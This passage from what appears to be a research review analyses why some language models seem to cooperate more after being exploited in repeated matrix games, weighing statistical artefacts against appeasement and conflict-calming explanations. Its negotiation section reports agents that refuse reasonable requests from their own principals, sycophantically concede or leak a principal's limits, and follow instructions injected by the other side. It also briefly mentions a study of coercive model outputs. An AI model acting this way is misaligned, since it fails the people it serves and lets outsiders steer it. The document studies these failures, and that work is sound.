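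A tempting shortcut is to look only at rounds in which the two players disagreed. If a model cooperates more after being exploited (CD) than after exploiting its partner (DC), it seems to be rewarding bad treatment. But subtracting reciprocity from persistence gives

½(CC + CD − DC − DD) − ½(CC + DC − CD − DD) = CD − DC

because CC and DD cancel. The gap between the two disagreement rates is therefore always equal to persistence minus reciprocity. It is positive for any model that follows its own last move more than its partner's, even one that reciprocates. Han and colleagues warn that researchers often mistake this gap for a measure of reciprocity. On their own data, the mistake would make all six models look inverted.

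| Model | Persistence | Reciprocity | CD − DC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28.8 | +24.3 | +4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 27.7 | +14.1 | +13.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 57.3 | +16.9 | +40.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 69.0 | +18.9 | +50.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 62.0 | −17.1 | +79.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 74.9 | −9.5 | +84.4 |

(All figures are in percentage points.)

Affonso did not use the shortcut, but the study's index also leaves out the model's own last move. Pal and colleagues raise a related objection to an earlier study that used whole games to estimate how often models cooperated after each type of round. The models could see up to 20 past rounds, so the rates summarised what happened in those games and were not necessarily the rules the models were following. Llama's rates of 14.3% and 22.2% are the same kind of summary.

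### A model on a schedule

Accounting for one previous move is not enough if a model's habits span several rounds. Suppose a model ignores its partner and always cooperates in rounds 4 and 8 of a ten-round game, and it plays one game against each of four scripts.

| Partner | Cooperated after cooperation | Cooperated after defection |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 2 of 9 | no such rounds |
| Always defect | no such rounds | 2 of 9 |
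| Tit-for-tat | 0 of 3 | 2 of 6 |
| Grim trigger | 0 of 1 | 2 of 8 |
| All four | 2 of 13 (15%) | 6 of 23 (26%) |

The index is −11 points, and both rates are close to Llama's. Most of the effect comes from tit-for-tat, which returns the model's cooperation one round later. By the time the model could respond, its schedule has it defecting again. The model still looks inverted when persistence is separated out. Against tit-for-tat, it cooperates in none of the three rounds that follow exploitation of the partner, but in two of the four that follow mutual defection.

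However, a schedule can explain Llama's index only if the model spreads out its cooperative moves or makes them in later rounds. A model that cooperated only in the first two rounds would have an index of about +15 points against the same four scripts.

There is some evidence that Llama does spread out its cooperative moves within a game. If it had made ten independent choices in each game, with a 19.9% chance of cooperating each time, its cooperation rate would have varied between games with a standard deviation of 12.6 percentage points. The actual standard deviation was 9.9, and with 346 games, chance would usually shift it by only about half a point. Differences between games and partners, or any tendency to repeat moves, should have raised it above 12.6. For it to be this low, cooperating in one round must have made Llama less likely to cooperate in some other rounds of the same game.

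Of the 25 models in Affonso's study, only Llama has a smaller spread than independent choices would give. Gemini 2.0 Flash has the same standard deviation as Llama, 9.9 points, but it cooperated only 8.3% of the time, and independent choices at that rate would give 8.7 points. So Llama is both the only inverted model and the only one with unusually regular play. This combination could be a coincidence, but it is what a schedule would produce.

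In the single-round trials by Pal and colleagues, Llama's persistence was also slightly negative, at −14 points, so it was a little less likely to cooperate if it had just cooperated. Llama 2, an older model, showed a clearer pattern of this sort in an experiment by Fontana, Pierri and Aiello that Pal and colleagues describe. It played 100 rounds against a partner that always defected. When it could see the full history, it began cooperating unconditionally after round 50, although its partner had not changed.

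The small spread may come from how the study scored cooperation. In the public goods games, players contribute anything from 0 to 10 tokens, and Affonso does not state how large a contribution has to be to count as cooperation. If the study recorded contributions as fractions, a model that gave two tokens every time would have a cooperation rate of 20% in every game. Those games would reduce the spread even if the model followed no schedule.

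### Misread options

A model might also respond to its partner but misunderstand the moves. It would look inverted, though, only if it misread one side's moves and not the other's.

Affonso's prompts leave some room for an artefact. The paper describes the letters for the two options as fixed within each game, but also gives an example in which cooperating is option J in one round and option F in the next. If the letters did change meaning and the history in the prompt kept the old ones, a model copying its partner's last letter would match its partner's move only half the time. Its index would then be about zero and its cooperation rate close to 50%, and neither matches Llama's results. Claude Opus 4.6 also played almost perfect tit-for-tat in the same study, which it could hardly have done if the history had been scrambled.

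A misreading is more plausible for Qwen3 235B. The interrogation game stated its outcomes as penalties, but the Arabic and Chinese prompts told the model to maximise its reward. A model that misread the penalties as rewards would treat mutual cooperation as earning 2 points and being exploited as earning 10. If it repeated moves that seemed to score well, it would keep cooperating after being exploited and stop after mutual cooperation, as Qwen3 235B tended to do.

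The same mistake would explain why Qwen3 235B cooperated more when the prompt called it selfish, since cooperating would seem to have a higher payoff whatever the partner did. But a model making this mistake should also return to cooperating after exploiting its partner, which would seem to have earned it nothing, and keep defecting after mutual defection, which would seem to have earned it 6. Qwen3 235B responded about the same way in both cases.

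### What the artefact view has trouble explaining

Chance is unlikely to fully explain Llama's gap. The gap is more than five standard errors from zero if the rounds are independent, and still about 1.9 if each game counts as one observation instead of nine. This answers only the objection that the gap is noise, not that it comes from pooling or schedules. Those produce a real gap, which would look more certain if more games of the same kind were collected.

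Pooling also affected the other 24 models, but none had a negative index. The three flat or nearly flat models, GPT-5 Nano, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are the most useful comparison, because pooling should have pushed their indices below zero if it strongly favoured negative values. However, these models may have divided their cooperation between the games differently from Llama.

The small spread in Llama's cooperation rate also counts against the pooling explanation. If Llama cooperated 10% of the time in half its games and 28% in the other half, and made each choice independently, the standard deviation would be about 15 points instead of 9.9. Pooling could still be responsible, but only if Llama's play within each game was very regular, so this explanation is more plausible if Llama was also following a schedule.

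The evidence from other set-ups is mixed. The single-round trials by Pal and colleagues avoid all three problems because they used one game, the researchers chose the partner's previous move, and the model saw no earlier moves on which to base a schedule. Llama had an index of +58 in these trials, which supports the artefact view. But the trials also removed anything in a real ten-round sequence that might cause a true inversion.

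*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the set-up can change Llama 3.3 70B's behaviour. Copies of a model played each other for up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of another round after each one and instructions to aim for long-term reward. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated consistently in several of the four games, compared with about 20% of the time in Affonso's study. Both studies let the model reason before it chose, so reasoning alone cannot explain the difference. But a model that always cooperates with a copy of itself never has to respond to a defection, so these games don't provide a reciprocity index.

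The amount of history in the prompt also mattered for some models. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time when Liu and colleagues showed it the last two rounds and 21% when they showed it the last 80. When they replaced the real history with an invented cooperative one of the same length, cooperation largely recovered across the models they tested. Models therefore react to the content of the history. But the history contains both players' moves, so we can't tell from this result whether a model is responding to its partner or continuing its own habits.

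Models usually show ordinary reciprocity with controlled partners. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that models from several families and generations cooperated more with generous partners than with extortionate ones. This makes inversion less likely to be a general trait, but it doesn't rule it out in particular models. Jung and colleagues used the same two kinds of partner and found that Llama 3.1 8B cooperated more with the extortionate ones.

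### Why Qwen and Gemini are harder to explain away

The artefact view is much less plausible for the two inverted models in the interrogation game. Han and colleagues used only one game and separated reciprocity from persistence. They also resampled whole games, which allows for dependence between rounds and between the two players, and both partner effects stayed clearly negative.

Another advantage of the design is that every model played against a copy of itself. If a model ignores its partner, so does its copy, and neither player's habits can affect the other's moves. The instructions to be cooperative or selfish cannot create a link between the players' moves either, since Han and colleagues used all four combinations equally often. Both copies would share any schedule of moves, but a shared schedule could produce an inversion only if it switched back and forth between cooperation and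 defection, and these two models mostly repeated their last move.

Pooling across payoff scales and languages should also work in the opposite direction, raising the ordinary index, because a model and its copy cooperate more in the same conditions. This is less certain once the model's own last move is held fixed. Some conditions may contain more games in which the model never changes its move, and its copy may also cooperate more or less in those conditions. This could shift the result in either direction, so each language and scale would be worth checking separately.

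The measured inversion may still be exaggerated. Suppose some copies of Qwen3 235B always cooperate, and their partners respond backwards by defecting. Many of the rounds after a copy is exploited will then come from copies that would have cooperated anyway, which makes the partner effect look larger than it is. But this can only amplify an inversion that already exists, because it requires some copies to respond backwards.

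### Settling the question with existing data

Affonso has published every move from every game, so researchers could test the artefact view for Llama 3.3 70B without running the model again. The cleanest test would use only the four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and only the three scripted partners that don't react to the model: always cooperate, always defect, and random, which cooperates half the time. It would compare Llama's cooperation rates after cooperation and after defection within each version, then average the results. Pooling, reactive partners or a fixed schedule would not produce a consistent gap in this test.

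With five games for each combination, this test would have at most 540 usable rounds and a margin of error of about 7 points either way. It could only just detect a gap of 8 points, and a result near zero would not rule out a small inversion.

A second analysis could therefore use all of Llama's prisoner's dilemma games to estimate the effect of the partner's last move, holding constant the version of the game, the round number and the model's own last few moves. Resampling whole games would give the margin of error. A schedule would then show up as an effect of the round number or of the model's earlier moves. El Farol and the commons game would need their own analysis, because a negative index there may be good play.

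Han and colleagues have also published their games, which would allow a similar check on Qwen3 235B. If the mistaken instruction led the model to read penalties as prizes, the inversion should be concentrated in the Arabic and Chinese games and weak or absent in the English, French and Vietnamese ones.

If Llama's gap disappeared in both of the first two analyses, Llama would belong with the flat models, and the label "anti-reciprocal" would be wrong. If the gap stayed around 8 points against partners that never react, pooling and schedules could not explain it, and something in the model would have to be causing it to respond to defection with cooperation.

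## The view that the model is appeasing a hostile partner

If the inversion is real, appeasement is probably the most intuitive explanation. Post-training rewards answers that people like, and people tend to dislike being contradicted, especially when they are already annoyed, so a model learns to give way to a displeased user. When the same model acts as an agent, a partner that defects, makes threats or refuses to compromise resembles that user, and the agent yields to end the displeasure. A friendly partner doesn't trigger this response.

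The appeasement view fits some of how models respond when people or programs pressure them verbally, but it fits the matrix games poorly, and all four inverted models come from those games.

### How a model could learn to yield

*Institutional AI* (2026) argues that when developers tune a model for human approval, agreeing with the other party often earns better ratings than disagreeing, so agreeableness gradually becomes a goal in itself. The habit is hard to spot because agreeable answers also look helpful.

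Post-trained models do give way more often than base models. Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of two small models in *No Matter Who You Are*. When a user questioned a correct answer without giving a reason, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B abandoned the answer 48% of the time and the post-trained version 72%. For Gemma 2 9B, the figures were 58% and 75%. Llama 3.1 8B is also one of the four inverted models, though only on the narrower measure. The base models already gave way often, so post-training seems to have strengthened an existing tendency in these two models.

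Human ratings may not be essential either, since a model can learn to abandon correct answers by imitating helpful assistants. Sun and colleagues also post-trained a smaller Gemma model, whose base version abandoned only 2% of its correct answers. After training on examples of good replies, with no ratings involved, it abandoned 63%. Further training on preferred and rejected answers lowered this slightly, to 56%.

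This view also requires the habit to carry over from users to other parties. In the same training, Sun and colleagues labelled the person speaking to the model "John" instead of "user", then tested the model with five other names. It gave way to the others about as often (59%) as to John (56%). The researchers conclude that models are sycophantic towards anyone they recognise as the person they are addressing. They also found internal signals linked to this recognition. Strengthening these signals made post-trained models more sycophantic and weakening them made the models less so, but neither change had much effect on base models.

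However, all the names were in the user's place in the conversation, so the result is stronger evidence about a partner who writes to the agent directly than about one whose moves appear in a summary.

Finally, the partner has to replace the principal as the person the agent serves. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, point out that most agents are built for a setting where the only other person is the one they serve. "Help whoever you are talking to" is a good rule in that setting, but a bad one for an agent that takes instructions from a seller and then talks to a buyer.

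In Li and Shi's example, the seller of a car wants $15,000 and will accept no less than $12,000. The buyer makes a final offer of $11,500, and the seller's agent says that this works. Li and Shi regard this as sycophancy towards the other side and call the training behind it the root cause, but their experiments measure how often agents fail their principals, not why. One of the two works at Pine AI, a company that sells agents for disputing bills by phone.

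*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) offers a similar argument as a possible explanation for the early concessions in its own negotiation experiments. A model trained to be agreeable has an incentive to concede early, whether or not that is good strategy.

### Compliance as appeasement

Hryszko (2026) extends this idea in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter–Möbius Loops?* The title refers to the fault in Arthur C. Clarke's fiction that makes the computer HAL turn on its crew after it is given contradictory orders. Hryszko argues that language models face a similar contradiction. Developers train them to satisfy users but also train them on disguised attacks, which teaches them to be suspicious of users, so the user becomes a source of both reward and danger.

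Developmental psychologists describe a comparable situation in children whose caregivers both comfort and frighten them. These children may respond by placating the caregiver. Hryszko sees the same pattern in models that apologise too much, agree by reflex and struggle to hold a position under pushback. On this reading, their apparent cooperation would be appeasement. Hryszko claims only that the behaviour has the same structure, not that models have attachments or fears.

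This part of the paper interprets other researchers' findings on sycophancy. The paper's own experiment measured coercion, in 3,000 trials on four models. Changing how the system prompt described the model's relationship with people, while keeping its goals and instructions the same, reduced coercive outputs from 41.5% to 19.0% in Gemini 2.5 Pro. No one bargained with the models, so the experiment can't show whether they yield to hostile partners. Hryszko expects a model to switch from compliance to coercion when complying fails to remove a serious enough threat, so under this theory yielding doesn't simply grow with pressure.

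### Threats that would harm no one

The most suggestive finding for the appeasement view is a side remark in Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026). *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* tests ways to redirect threats towards something harmless, using 101 scenarios written with the help of GPT-4. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to pay to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory. Each scenario also has a pointless version, in which the other side threatens to spend its money on something the target doesn't care about, such as baking pineapple pizzas.

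In preliminary runs, even strong models often gave in to the pointless threats as much as to the real ones. A model that weighed the consequences of refusing would have ignored the pointless threats. Giving in to both is roughly what we would expect from a model that appeases whoever threatens it, since the other party is just as demanding in both versions.

The evidence is limited, however. Oesterheld and colleagues give no rates for these preliminary runs, and some models in them seemed never to give in to threats. They then told the models not to give in to pointless threats, because they could not test their methods otherwise, so the main results don't show the default behaviour. The models are also old, from the generation of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3.

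The researchers suggest that the cause is instead the models' training text. Pointless threats are probably rare there, and when someone does make a strange threat, there is usually a reason to expect it to work. A model may therefore predict that the target will give in, even if its partner is not displeased.

None of the scenarios has the other side repeat its request without a threat, a comparison that is also needed to support the appeasement view. Some models might have bought the directory listing even without a threat.

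### Giving way under pushback

Most recent work on yielding concerns answers to questions, where there is nothing to bargain over. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models in conversations with repeated feedback and chances to reconsider. Models that reason before answering yielded 17.3% of the time and the others 21.5%. A model's sycophancy could vary with the number of turns and the kind of feedback. This supports the idea that continued pressure makes models more likely to yield, although they did not yield in most cases.

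But giving way is not necessarily an attempt to please. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave four recent models multiple-choice questions that they could answer correctly, then added a claim that a particular wrong answer was right, varying who made it. The models followed a user more often than a neutral third party, which fits the appeasement view. However, they followed an apparent expert or the result of a lookup tool far more often than they followed a user. When the user and a reliable source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source.

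In another test, Shapira and colleagues told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. In both cases the models' score depended only on accuracy. The user's mistaken belief had about the same effect either way, which is hard to explain if the models were seeking approval. The researchers conclude that models give too much weight to information in the prompt, including what the user believes.

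Models that resisted the user also tended to resist good sources. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of suggestions from a user and 27% of those from a credible source, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. On half the questions in this comparison, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggestion was correct, so Opus 5 sometimes rejected suggestions it should have accepted.

Defenders of the appeasement view can reply that a habit learned from pleasing people may persist when there is no one to please. That is plausible, but it weakens the claim, because the agent would no longer be yielding to end anyone's displeasure, only repeating a habit that once had that effect.

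The two explanations also differ on why an agent accepts a poor "final offer" in a negotiation. It may be placating the other side, or it may believe that the offer is final. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, believing the evidence would not produce inversion, because a partner's defection is evidence that it may defect again, which is a reason to defect.

### Pressure from the other side of a negotiation

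Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tested 17 open-weight models as agents for people seeking refunds, disputing bills or selling goods. A program played the other side and used seven tactics in each of 205 situations. Four of the tactics changed only what the program said, not what it conceded: inventing a deadline, citing a nonexistent rule, probing for private information and inserting an instruction into a message. In 48% of the agreements across all models, the agent breached at least one duty to the person it represented, for instance by going below that person's limit or revealing it.

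The hidden instruction was the most effective tactic on average, though not for nine of the 17 models. Depending on the model, agents followed it 5% to 57% of the time when they received it. This looks more like obedience than appeasement, because an agent that follows the other side's instruction has confused whose orders to take, and it may make that mistake even when nobody is displeased.

None of the seven tactics was open anger. *Deal Me Maybe* (2026), which studies emotion in negotiations between models, notes that earlier research largely treated negotiating agents as emotionally neutral. There is therefore little evidence about openly angry partners, the case that the appeasement view should explain best.

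Li and Shi put 13 models under social pressure, with partners who probed, flattered and invented deadlines. Nine failed their principals in at most 20% of runs. Three failed in more than half, but mostly by refusing reasonable requests from their own principals, which is nearly the opposite of giving way to a partner. The failure rates include leaks and refusals as well as concessions, so the agents conceded under pressure less often than they failed overall. However, two-thirds of the runs included instructions to be loyal to the principal, which may have made the agents firmer.

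If agents concede because the partner is the only one talking to them, they should become tougher when the user they represent joins the conversation. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models and found that they did. When a simulated user took part, agents conceded in smaller steps in six of seven games and earned that user 13.7% more on average.

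But the gain disappeared when the user replied to every question with a stock phrase such as "I'll leave it to you". About half the gain remained when the user spoke normally before the negotiation and then switched to stock phrases. What the user said therefore seems to have mattered more than simply having a user to please. The comparison is imperfect, because agents with a user had to learn that person's preferences by asking, while agents working alone were given them in the prompt.

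### Which partner is displeased?

The matrix games are harder to explain as appeasement. In Affonso's prompts, a defection is a letter in a list of past moves, such as F instead of J, with no complaint, threat or angry word. The researcher asks for the next move, and the partner never speaks to the model. To find a defection hostile, the model has to work out from the payoffs how it affected the model's score.

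If the model does work through the payoffs, its reasoning should also include the partner's score, and a partner that has just defected often has little reason to be displeased. With the payoffs used earlier, a partner that defects while the agent cooperates gets 5 points, the highest possible score. A partner has the most reason to complain when it cooperates and the agent defects, because it then gets nothing.

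Suppose an agent became 5 percentage points more likely to cooperate for every point by which its partner fell short of 5. The table shows how much this would add to the agent's chance of cooperating after each kind of round.

| Previous round | Partner's score | Added chance of cooperating (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3 | +10 |
| Agent defected, partner cooperated | 0 | +25 |
| Agent cooperated, partner defected | 5 | 0 |
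| Both defected | 1 | +20 |

The average increase is 17.5 points after the partner cooperated and 10 after it defected. If the four kinds of round count equally, this raises the reciprocity index by 7.5 points. An agent that tried to make up for its partner's losses would therefore look more reciprocal, not inverted. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did the opposite after its own defections. It cooperated less when it had just exploited its partner than when both had defected.

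Appeasement can produce inversion only if the model reacts to defection as a hostile act, regardless of how much the partner gained from it. That is more plausible in the interrogation game used by Han and colleagues, where the partner is a fellow suspect and defecting can look like betrayal. But then the model should cooperate more after any defection by its partner. Qwen3 235B did so only when it had cooperated itself, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite only when it had defected. These results don't fit a general habit of yielding to hostility, though Qwen might have been placating an exploiter and Gemini might have been backing down after retaliation.

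### The cooperative partner

Appeasement also doesn't explain why an agent would exploit a partner that cooperates, which is the other half of the pattern. Sycophancy would, if anything, make the agent cooperate with such a partner, since models flatter and agree with contented users too. An agent that treated every partner this way would cooperate with all of them and have an index near zero.

One reply is that the model needs no special reason to exploit cooperators, because it may defect most of the time by default and cooperate only under pressure. For Llama 3.3 70B, appeasement would then have to explain only the 7.9-point difference between its responses to defection and cooperation. A small amount of appeasement would make a model that otherwise barely responds to its partner's moves look inverted, but the same amount would not be noticeable in a strong reciprocator such as Claude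 Opus 4.6.

Llama's opening moves count against this reply. The model cooperated in an estimated quarter of its opening rounds, compared with 22% of rounds after its partner defected and 14% after its partner cooperated. So it was no more cooperative after a defection than in the opening round. The larger change was a drop after the partner cooperated, which appeasement doesn't explain. This comparison is only suggestive, because the model might have cooperated less in later rounds whatever its partner did.

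The view also predicts more inversion than Affonso found. All 25 of Affonso's models are post-trained, and sycophancy is common among such models, but only Llama 3.3 70B had a negative index. The view could still be right if models differ greatly in how sycophantic they are, as Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 did, but then the most sycophantic models should also be the most inverted. The studies here do not test this, because they measured sycophancy in only one of the four inverted models, Llama 3.1 8B.

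### Agreeable words and actual concessions

Even a strong tendency to sound agreeable may have little effect on what an agent does. For example, an agent can tell an angry buyer "I completely understand" without lowering the price. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) notes that a model can offer praise and validation without changing its judgment. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) similarly measures whether a model says it agrees with another agent separately from whether it changes its own answer.

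Agreeable advice can also have effects that its tone doesn't suggest. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, asked 1,500 people which way they leaned on a range of economic decisions, then let some of them discuss each decision with a chatbot. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning. Yet the choices of people with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they did among people who had no chat, though most of the experts surveyed had expected the chats to push them further apart. A more sycophantic version of the chatbot weakened this effect but did not reverse it.

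That experiment measured people's decisions rather than an agent's moves, so it bears on appeasement only indirectly. Affonso, whose games are more relevant, found that across the 25 models, the share a model demanded in bargaining games had little to do with how often it cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. A model that gives way in one kind of game may therefore hold firm in the other, and a high sycophancy score would not show which game it gives way in.

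## The view that training taught the model to calm conflict

Another possibility is that post-training taught the model to reduce conflict. Developers want their models to be harmless as well as agreeable, so they reward them for refusing to threaten or retaliate and for calming heated conversations. A model could learn from this to respond to hostility with conciliation. It would then cooperate when its partner defects in a game, to keep the conflict from getting worse.

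Calming conflict differs from appeasement because it aims to reduce conflict rather than satisfy the partner. The two usually lead to the same move when the model is a party to the conflict, but to different responses when it advises or mediates between other people. Suppose an angry user wants help taking revenge on a neighbour. An appeasing model would help because the user is the one talking to it, while a calming model would suggest talking to the neighbour, even if that annoyed the user. The studies discussed below could not show this difference because their models were always players or parties to a dispute.

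The two explanations also imply different results in matrix games. Suppose an agent becomes 5 percentage points more likely to cooperate for each defection in the previous round, including its own. The increase is zero after mutual cooperation, 5 points if one side defected and 10 if both did. It averages 2.5 points after the partner cooperated and 7.5 after the partner defected, which lowers the reciprocity index by 5 points. Making up for the partner's losses would instead raise the index, so calming is the better candidate explanation for inversion.

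However, the same rule lowers persistence by 5 points, because the agent's own defections also count as conflict. That doesn't fit the interrogation game used by Han and colleagues, where the two inverted models mostly repeated their own last move. A habit that strong could hide a weak calming rule, but there is no sign of one in the persistence figures.

### When forgiveness pays

Answering a defection with cooperation can be a good policy when players make mistakes. If one accident starts two tit-for-tat players taking turns defecting, they average 2.5 points a round instead of 3. A second accident can leave them both defecting, for 1 point each. Generous tit-for-tat avoids this by sometimes cooperating after a defection. The fixed programs in the tournaments in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) included a version that forgives 10% of defections.

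After one accident, two players following this rule also take turns defecting. But in each round, the player whose partner has just defected has a 10% chance of forgiving, and the first time this happens, both return to cooperation. The return takes ten rounds on average, or about 15 if a second accident has left both players defecting.

More forgiveness ends feuds sooner but makes the agent easier to exploit. In a long game against an agent with forgiveness rate *g*, a partner that always cooperates earns 3 points a round, and one that always defects earns an average of 5*g* + (1 − *g*), or 1 + 4*g*. A partner that alternates earns 5 points when it defects, because the agent is responding to cooperation, and an average of 3*g* when it cooperates, for an overall average of (5 + 3*g*)/2. Alternating therefore earns more than always cooperating when *g* is above one-third.

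| Forgiveness rate | Average rounds to end a feud after one accident | Most a partner can earn per round by defecting | Reciprocity index (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (tit-for-tat) | does not end | 2.5 | +100 |
| 10% | 10 | 2.65 | +90 |
| 33% | 3 | 3 | +67 |
| 50% | 2 | 3.25 | +50 |
| 100% (always cooperate) | 1 | 5 | 0 |

The index is positive at every rate below 100%, and it is at least 67 points at every rate that doesn't reward exploitation. Forgiveness alone never makes the index negative, because a negative index means cooperating less with a peaceful partner than with a hostile one.

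An agent trying to calm conflict would have even less reason to defect against a cooperative partner. That is the most hostile move in the game, since it cuts the partner's score from 3 to 0 and invites retaliation. If the agent cooperated once the partner retaliated, it would be calming a conflict it had started.

### Forgiveness in different model families

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran seven tournaments in which language models and fixed programs played the prisoner's dilemma against each other. Programs and models gained or lost copies in the next phase depending on how well they scored. Each match had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after each round, depending on the tournament.

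Google's Gemini models exploited cooperators and retaliated against defectors. OpenAI's models cooperated more, and did badly as a result when many of the other players were hostile. Claude 3 Haiku, which played only in the last tournament, was the most forgiving. It was willing to return to cooperation both after its partner had exploited it and after it had exploited its partner. We would expect both from a calming rule, because calming a conflict takes making amends as well as forgiving. Despite being more forgiving, Claude 3 Haiku did better than OpenAI's model when the two met.

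Newer models rarely forgave defections in Affonso's games. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated after 91.7% of its partner's cooperative moves and 4.1% of its defections, for an index of 87.6 points. GPT-4.1 had rates of 72.2% and 1.5%, and Gemini 3 Pro had rates of 77.5% and 2.8%. All three forgave less often than the generous program in the tournaments. Gemini 3.1 Pro forgave only 0.4% of defections.

Claude Opus 4.6 rarely cooperated after a defection, so the reply Affonso uses to illustrate its behavior is atypical. In that reply, the model cooperates after a defection because "cooperation benefits us both in the long run", which sounds like a rule for calming conflict. The model also cooperated in 56.9% of final rounds, when defecting could no longer bring retaliation. It therefore seems to value cooperation for more than its strategic benefits, although it usually withholds cooperation from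 partners that defect.

The Claude results in Affonso's data are a problem for the idea that harmlessness training produces inversion. Claude models were among the most cooperative and had some of the highest indices. If their training taught them to keep the peace, it made them cooperate reliably with peaceful partners, which raises the index.

### Llama as a peacemaker

Llama 3.3 70B, the inverted model in Affonso's study, looks like a peacemaker in *The Memory Curse*, where Liu and colleagues examined the reasoning that models wrote before each move. They describe Llama and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, another steady cooperator, as often using cooperation as a signal to preserve trust or repair it after an early defection.

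Their example comes from a public goods game with three players. After one player keeps its point instead of contributing it, a copy of Qwen2.5-Coder contributes anyway, reasoning that this "could signal to Player 3 that cooperation is possible". The calming view predicts this kind of reasoning, but the example is from Qwen, and the passages quoted from Llama come after other players have cooperated. In one, Llama writes that the others cooperated in the last two rounds and that it will keep contributing.

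Llama's copies gave each other few defections to respond to. They never defected in 23 of the 24 prisoner's dilemma runs in which they wrote out their reasoning and could see at least one past round.

The exception was a trust game, in which mutual cooperation earned each player 10 points, mutual defection earned each 4, and one of the two players could earn 20 by defecting alone. When the copies could see only the last round, they always cooperated. When they could see two rounds, cooperation fell to 51%, and with 80 rounds it was 7%. If Llama had a strong tendency to calm conflict, it should have helped the copies recover from these defections, but they mostly kept defecting.

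Written reasoning reduced cooperation. With 80 rounds of history and no written reasoning, Llama cooperated every time. Liu and colleagues suggest that models use their reasoning to list past defections, which makes retaliation easier to justify.

The researchers replaced part of the 80-round history with invented cooperation. Llama then cooperated 97% of the time if only the last two rounds were real, 54% if the last 20 were real, and 13% if the last 60 were. It cooperated more after a peaceful history than after a hostile one, which is the opposite of inversion, although it may partly have been continuing the pattern of its own earlier moves.

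Some of what looks like forgiveness may also come from a short memory. When Liu and colleagues paired a copy that could see two rounds with one that could see 80, the first cooperated 32% of the time and the second 13%.

### Rewards instead of punishments

Llama was also highly cooperative in a public goods experiment in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every copy received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pot, which grew by 60% before the group shared it equally. The copies could also join a group whose members could spend one token to reward another member with one token or punish them by taking three away.

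Llama contributed an average of 18.7 tokens, slightly more than the 18.3 that people had contributed in an earlier experiment with the same design. It almost always joined the group with rewards and punishments, but it gave only about 6 punishments for every 100 rewards, while people gave 166. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 also favored rewards, giving at least 20 for each punishment.

Llama's preference for rewards fits a model that avoids hostile acts, but Llama had little to punish. It played in groups of its own copies, which contributed at least 15 tokens in 92% of cases and never 5 or fewer. Rewarding members who contribute is ordinary reciprocity. A better test would be whether Llama rewards a member who has contributed nothing, which these groups couldn't show because every member contributed.

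Llama's high contributions may also have come partly from a misunderstanding. In one passage, it reasoned that contributing everything would maximise the project's earnings and therefore its own payoff. But when all seven copies are in the same group, a player gets back only about 0.23 tokens for each token it contributes, because the seven players share the 1.6 tokens produced. A player gains from contributing only if doing so leads to enough rewards or encourages others to contribute. Llama mentioned both effects, so the misunderstanding is probably not the whole explanation.

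Some models with more training in reasoning contributed much less. OpenAI's o1-mini contributed 5.4 tokens on average, and 5 or fewer in 69% of cases. The justification in its output was that contributing nothing maximised its own payoff.

### Why the same model looks so different

The studies that found such different levels of cooperation in Llama 3.3 70B differed in several ways that could account for the gap.

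| Study | What Llama knew about the game's length | Partners | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affonso | exactly ten rounds | scripts, other models and copies | 20% of rounds in a mix of games |
| Liu and colleagues, prisoner's dilemma | 99% chance of another round | copies | nearly 100% when it could see past rounds |
| Liu and colleagues, trust game | 99% chance of another round | copies | 7% to 100%, depending on the history shown |
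| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | the number of the current round | copies | 94% of tokens contributed |

Players who know when a game will end have a standard reason to defect. In the tenth and final round, there is no future cooperation to protect, so a player that only wants points will defect. If both players expect this, they have no future cooperation to protect in the ninth round either, and the same reasoning continues back to the first. Game theorists call this backward induction.

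This argument does not apply when another round is 99% likely, as in the prisoner's dilemma used by Liu and colleagues. Defecting against a cooperator in that game gains 100 points once but may lose 100 points in every later round, and there are on average 99 more rounds. Liu and colleagues also told the model in the prompt that its current move might influence the other player. A model that follows ordinary strategic reasoning could therefore mostly defect in Affonso's games and cooperate in Liu's, without any rule about calming conflict.

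Llama's cooperation also depended on how much history it could see. When it reasoned about the prisoner's dilemma with no past rounds in view, it cooperated only 36% of the time, but it cooperated almost every time once it could see even one past round of its game with a copy. The 36% rate is much closer to its behaviour in Affonso's study, where it seems to have cooperated in about a quarter of opening rounds.

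The most important difference may be how the partners behaved. Copies of a cooperative model always cooperate with each other, while Llama's partners in Affonso's games mostly defected.

These differences explain why Llama's overall level of cooperation changed so much, but not why it would cooperate more after a defection than after cooperation. If the inversion in Affonso's data is real, something else must cause it.

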